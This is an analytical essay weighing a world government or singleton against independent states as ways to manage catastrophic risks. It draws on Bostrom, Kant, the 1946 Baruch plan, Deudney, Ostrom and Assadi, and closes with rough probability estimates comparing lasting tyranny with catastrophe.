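A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In 2005 Bostrom listed four problems that a singleton could solve and many independent agencies might not. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows. It could prevent a race to colonise space that would use up shared resources. It could stop a state or small group with a decisive technological lead from harming everyone else or taking most of the wealth. And it could change which behaviour is rewarded, so that competition does not gradually produce a way of life that nobody wants.

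A group with such a lead might itself become the singleton. Bostrom's point is that one created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

Jebari and Adler defend a similar view against the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubted that a world state would reduce the risk of extinction by much. Thorstad reasoned that a government cares about extinction in proportion to the number of people it governs. Since the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, a world state would care only about twenty times as much as the American government does. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from ending rivalry between great powers, because a government without rivals has less reason to build dangerous weapons quickly and carelessly.

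The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that a system that can push an asteroid away from the earth could also push one towards it. Among states that distrust each other, such a system might increase the danger it was meant to remove.

Their reply is persuasive for wars and arms races, but it doesn't cover accidents or attacks by private groups, which could happen even in a world without rival states. To prevent those, a world authority would also have to control what people do inside each country.

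### Policing individuals and compelling states

Bostrom (2019) accepted this consequence after considering milder remedies. One is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, for example by funding outbreak monitoring while discouraging research into cheaper ways to enrich uranium. This can delay the danger, but it is not enough if protection is always much harder than destruction.

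Another remedy is to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. Bostrom thought halving their number might reduce the risk from widely available weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. If a single attacker can devastate civilization, cutting the number of willing attackers from eighty to forty makes little difference.

Bostrom concluded that protection against the whole range of possible dangers requires two new capacities. The first is preventive policing, which would let states stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction. In an extreme version he imagined, everyone would wear a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings and alert an officer to suspicious behaviour, and the officer could question the wearer or send the police. He estimated that such a system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1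 per cent of world output.

The second is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even where their vital security interests are at stake. It could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and submit to inspections, and might keep an arsenal in case someone cheated. It could also compel a state to monitor its citizens, even if that state's constitution protected their privacy. Bostrom compared states that refused to do so with failed states that shelter pirates and terrorists.

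His proposal is narrower than a general world government, since the authority would need power only over problems that could devastate civilization. It also need not be democratic, since a superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would meet the argument's requirements.

Bostrom suggested that states could build the surveillance system in advance but leave most of it switched off, because a new danger might give them only hours or days to react. He quoted the writer Julian Sanchez's objection that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if it fell into the wrong hands. One answer is to require several independent parties to approve each use. Another is that a system designed carefully in calm times might prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic. Both answers depend on the safeguards surviving a change of government or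 a real emergency.

*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson's reply to Bostrom, also warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom wrote that his paper gave one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but he left open whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He recommended starting with smaller steps, such as tracking laboratory equipment and checking the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous germs.

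### How other societies limit a bad government

A bad government today exists alongside better ones, and Bostrom described several ways in which this limits the damage it can do. Other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene in its affairs. Its people can emigrate, and new technologies reach it from abroad. The example of a more prosperous society may also inspire reform or revolution. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, a single authority governing the whole world, and with good enough surveillance such a government might last forever.

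The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a world dictatorship would be free to stagnate. A dictator with foreign rivals needs new technology to keep up with them, even though new ideas can threaten his rule. Without rivals, he could forbid almost all change.

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's political division after Rome helped make modern economic growth possible. At its height, Rome ruled about four fifths of Europe's population, and no later empire ruled as large a share for long. People with new ideas could look for another patron when a ruler turned them away, and competing states had to look for better methods. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal but found support in Castile. When the Ming court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, China had no rival court to continue them.

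Division cannot be the whole explanation, since India was also divided for much of its history but did not industrialise first. More importantly, Scheidel's argument is about progress rather than safety. Competition between European states also produced better weapons and overseas conquest. Jebari and Adler cite the same book to support their claim that threatened great powers take dangerous risks. If competition speeds up invention in general, it will speed up dangerous inventions too.

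Separate states also make it less likely that one mistake will ruin everyone. In *What Got Us Here Won't Get Us There*, Fabiano and Caleiro compared a fully united humanity to a population in which everyone has the same immune system. They considered a society that would split into different groups when it sensed danger and reunite afterwards, but admitted that this sounded like science fiction. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could deliberately preserve different societies within it. This variety would help against a bad economic policy or a flawed technology, but less against a contagious virus, which can spread between societies however much their institutions differ.

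### Kant's "soulless despotism"

Immanuel Kant preferred many independent states to one world monarchy, even though he thought neighbouring states were always in danger of war. In *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he feared that a single power would become a "soulless despotism", stifle "the seeds of the good" and finally fall into anarchy. A despot could keep the peace by making everyone weak. Kant hoped instead for a peace based on a balance among states in "liveliest competition".

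Scholars disagree about why Kant thought a world state risked despotism. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (Kleingeld, 2004) links the danger to a world state created by force, which would leave room for one that states joined freely. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (Fang, 2024) argues that the danger lies in the world state itself, however it was formed. Kant accepted that most states had begun in violence and could still improve through gradual reform.

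According to Fang, a world state would lack two things that make such reform possible. The first is foreign rivals. A king with rivals needs a strong economy, so he has to allow his subjects some freedom to trade and learn, and educated subjects can then press for better government. The second is wide public debate, since world affairs would be so remote from most people's lives that few would take an active part.

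Modern communications have weakened the second point, since people can now follow events on other continents as they happen. These communications can also help a ruler watch his subjects and enforce laws at a distance, so a world tyranny could last much longer than Kant expected.

Defenders of world government answer that a good constitution could prevent tyranny. The political theorist Koenig-Archibugi denies in *The controversial case for a world government* that such a government has to be tyrannical. Kant's own work supports part of this reply. He thought the problem of organising a state could be solved "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent", by setting their selfish aims against each other. Courts, elections and regional governments could do this in a world federation too, but if all of them failed at once, no outside country could help.

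Creating a world government, whatever its constitution, could also do great harm, which might outweigh the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If a great power tried to unite the world by force, it could cause the very war that a world government is supposed to prevent.

### Domination as a source of catastrophe

Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that large, dominating polities are themselves dangerous. He calls a society a "Goliath" if it is built on hierarchies in which some people control others' labour and resources. Goliaths grew where rulers could seize stored food such as grain, monopolise weapons, and keep people from leaving. The last condition resembles Carneiro's idea of land whose inhabitants cannot flee.

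In Kemp's account, the elites of a Goliath take more and more for themselves and compete with one another for power, which leaves the society poorer and less able to survive a drought, an invasion or an epidemic. Ordinary people sometimes benefited when a Goliath collapsed. After Rome fell, for example, many people in its former territories grew taller, a sign that they were better fed.

He thinks a collapse today would be far worse, because countries depend on one another, few people know how to grow their own food, and governments have nuclear weapons. He attributes much of the present danger to a few powerful states and companies that build weapons, burn fossil fuels or race to develop AI. His remedies include citizens' assemblies, chosen partly by lot, and a limit on personal wealth.

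The evidence on height shows only that some survivors lived better. It excludes those who died in the collapse, and a smaller population has more land per person. Kemp is right that only large organisations could build the first nuclear weapons, but states have also eradicated smallpox and phased out nearly all ozone-depleting gases. His argument is more convincing against a world government that behaved like today's great powers than against one that citizens could control, though such control may be harder to achieve among eight billion people.

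### An international owner for atomic energy

States could also create a world authority for one dangerous technology and remain independent in everything else. They came closest to this in 1946. According to Bostrom, most of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb favoured plans for international control, but by then they had little say in such decisions.

An American committee that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer worked out the idea in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The committee did not think inspectors could reliably keep national atomic programmes peaceful, because the same plants could make fuel for power stations or bombs. It therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium mines, own all plants able to make bomb material, and do its own research. Countries could do safer work under licence.

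Ownership was supposed to make inspection easier. If the authority alone were allowed to operate enrichment plants, inspectors who found any other plant would not have to work out what its owners intended. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alert the rest of the world, and other countries would have similar plants within reach.

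Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his representative, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added requirements that violators face swift punishment and that no country use its Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and he insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block that approach in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

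Some historians blame the plan's failure on Baruch's position on the veto, which Dean Acheson, one of the original plan's sponsors, had considered a mistake. But dropping that position might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and he had little reason to trust an international body in which the United States could usually count on a majority. The American timetable would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had the bomb, while the Soviet timetable would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check the Soviet Union.

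The plan might have needed less power over daily life than Bostrom's preventive policing, because making bomb material takes rare ore and large plants. The same method would be much harder to use on engineered pathogens, which people can make in small laboratories with common equipment. The plan's enforcement rules also show that an authority over one technology can threaten sovereignty almost as much as a world government. To punish the Soviet Union for building a bomb, the authority would have needed enough force to fight a great power, or members willing to fight for it.

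### Restraint without a world state

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that a world state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons would concentrate the power that makes them dangerous. He wanted to remove the danger without giving any authority that much power. According to Jebari and Adler, he proposed that states reduce the number of weapons ready for use, keep their parts apart, and make them slower to launch. Several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use them.

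For example, a state could store its warheads far from its missiles, under guards who answer to different authorities. A leader who wanted to attack would need their agreement and several days to assemble the weapons, and other states could see the preparations. Each state would keep some ability to retaliate, which would discourage the others from cheating.

Deudney found a partial precedent in the early United States, whose system of government he called the Philadelphian system. From 1787 the American states shared a federal government, but it had only a small army and the states had their own militias, so neither side could easily dominate the other. The arrangement made war between the states unlikely for more than seventy years. It then broke down over slavery, and the Civil War killed at least 600,000 people. The case shows that mutual restraint can work without concentrated force,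 but may fail when the parties disagree about something they consider vital.

Mutual restraint works best for weapons that governments own and can keep apart. It offers little protection against private groups or laboratory accidents that happen before any government has decided to act. States would also have to verify each other's precautions without revealing where their own weapons are vulnerable, a dilemma Coe and Vaynman described.

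### The fishers of Alanya and rival states

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed a shared resource without a ruler or private ownership. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described about a hundred fishers at Alanya, Turkey, who had fought over the best fishing spots until the early 1970s. They then listed the usable spots, spaced so that a net in one would not take the fish from the next.

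Each September the fishers drew lots for a starting position. Each boat moved one spot east every day until January, and then the boats moved back west. Since fish migrated along the coast, this gave everyone a fair chance at the best catches. It also made cheating easy to detect, because a fisher whose turn it was to use a good spot would be there early in the morning and would meet anyone who had tried to take it. The fishers settled most disputes in the local coffee house.

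States have also coordinated without a common ruler, for example to protect the ozone layer. Ostrom favoured many overlapping arrangements, in which cities, countries and international bodies each deal with part of a problem and learn from one another. If one arrangement fails, others may still work, and nobody needs to create a world authority first.

But no one is placed to notice a secret laboratory the way the rightful fisher, arriving at dawn, would notice a cheat. The victims of an accident there may live on another continent and learn of the danger only when they fall ill. The fishers also knew each other, expected to keep working together and could survive a few bad catches while they improved their rules. They had some help from the state too, because Turkish law recognised the role of local cooperatives.

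*Revisiting the Commons* (1999), by Ostrom and four colleagues, explains why cooperation is harder to achieve globally than locally. Global agreements involve more people with less in common, change has become faster, and states usually have to consent before a rule binds them. Villages can also learn from each other's failures, while humanity has only one planet to experiment on. Ostrom's work disproves the claim that shared problems always require a central ruler, but it does not show that rival states can manage a danger in which the first serious failure may be catastrophic.

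### Three ways to check competition

Assadi combines several of these positions in one scheme. He asks how humanity could avoid a future that competition produces but almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were often less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, farming spread to most of the world, though nobody had chosen that outcome for humanity.

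Any of three conditions could in principle prevent such a future:

- **World government.** An authority with a monopoly on legitimate force could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but lead to results nobody wants.
- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Independent states could agree on the same limits and make them hold.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** A society could ignore its competitors because they would be unable to conquer it.

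The last condition protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, whom farming peoples could not reach until ships improved.

The first two conditions are not always easy to tell apart. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when its first constitution gave the central government very little power.

If the future is bound to be an unchosen one when all three conditions are absent, the chance of such a future is at least:

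P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who put these at 60, 50 and 40 per cent would have to accept at least a 12 per cent chance of an unchosen future. The chance may be higher, because leaders who could control competition might still fail to.

Assadi deliberately separates unchosen futures from catastrophes. Competition could lead to a peaceful, lasting world that nobody wanted, and his formula assumes that humanity has not become extinct first. The formula is unsuitable for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, because luck could prevent one even if none of the conditions held.

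The conditions are still useful for thinking about catastrophic risk. Either world government or strong coordination could prevent a dangerous race. A defensive advantage would have to protect people from other countries' accidents as well as their armies. Better vaccines and air filters might do this for some pathogens, and would need much less trust between governments than a treaty. No comparable defence exists against a large nuclear attack.

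Assadi also discusses technologies that might strengthen coordination. States could place large deposits with a third party and lose them if they broke an agreement. Software could check a warhead and show inspectors only whether it was genuine, without revealing its design. But such tools can also be used to deceive. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest had to hide a flaw in software for this kind of inspection. The winning program could accept an object containing very little bomb material as a real warhead, which would let a country claim to have dismantled weapons it had kept.

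He thinks promoting coordination between states may be more promising than promoting world government, because a world government could become a global tyranny. Catastrophic risks leave less time to find out whether he is right, because an engineered virus could spread within weeks, while an unchosen future may take centuries to develop.

### Lasting tyranny against the risk that remains

Supporters and opponents of a world authority disagree partly about how likely it is to become a lasting tyranny. Ciliberti's data suggest that past empires had roughly a one in 300 chance of collapsing in any year. At that rate, a world tyranny would have less than a 4 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years. But it might last longer than those empires did, because it would have no neighbours and could use modern surveillance. If its yearly chance of collapse were only one in 3,000, it would have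 about a 72 per cent chance of lasting the thousand years.

Caplan guessed in 2008 that a totalitarian world government had a 5 per cent chance of arising within the next thousand years and then lasting for at least a thousand. This estimate allows for the possibility that no world government forms, so the chance of lasting tyranny would presumably be higher if one did.

The other disagreement is about how much safety limited agreements can provide. Suppose they would leave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe this century, and a world authority would reduce it to 4 per cent. Someone who thought a lasting tyranny as bad as a catastrophe should prefer the authority only if its chance of becoming such a tyranny was below 6 per cent. If better agreements left only a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, that limit would fall to 2 per cent. It would also fall for someone who considered tyranny worse,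 perhaps because survivors can rebuild after many catastrophes but might never escape a world dictatorship.

Nobody knows these figures, and they probably differ between technologies. Limited agreements are more likely to work where a weapon needs rare materials and large plants that inspectors can find. If a few people with ordinary equipment could make a virus that kills billions, such agreements might leave a much larger risk. A world authority would then be more useful, but it would also need intrusive surveillance, which could keep a tyranny in power.
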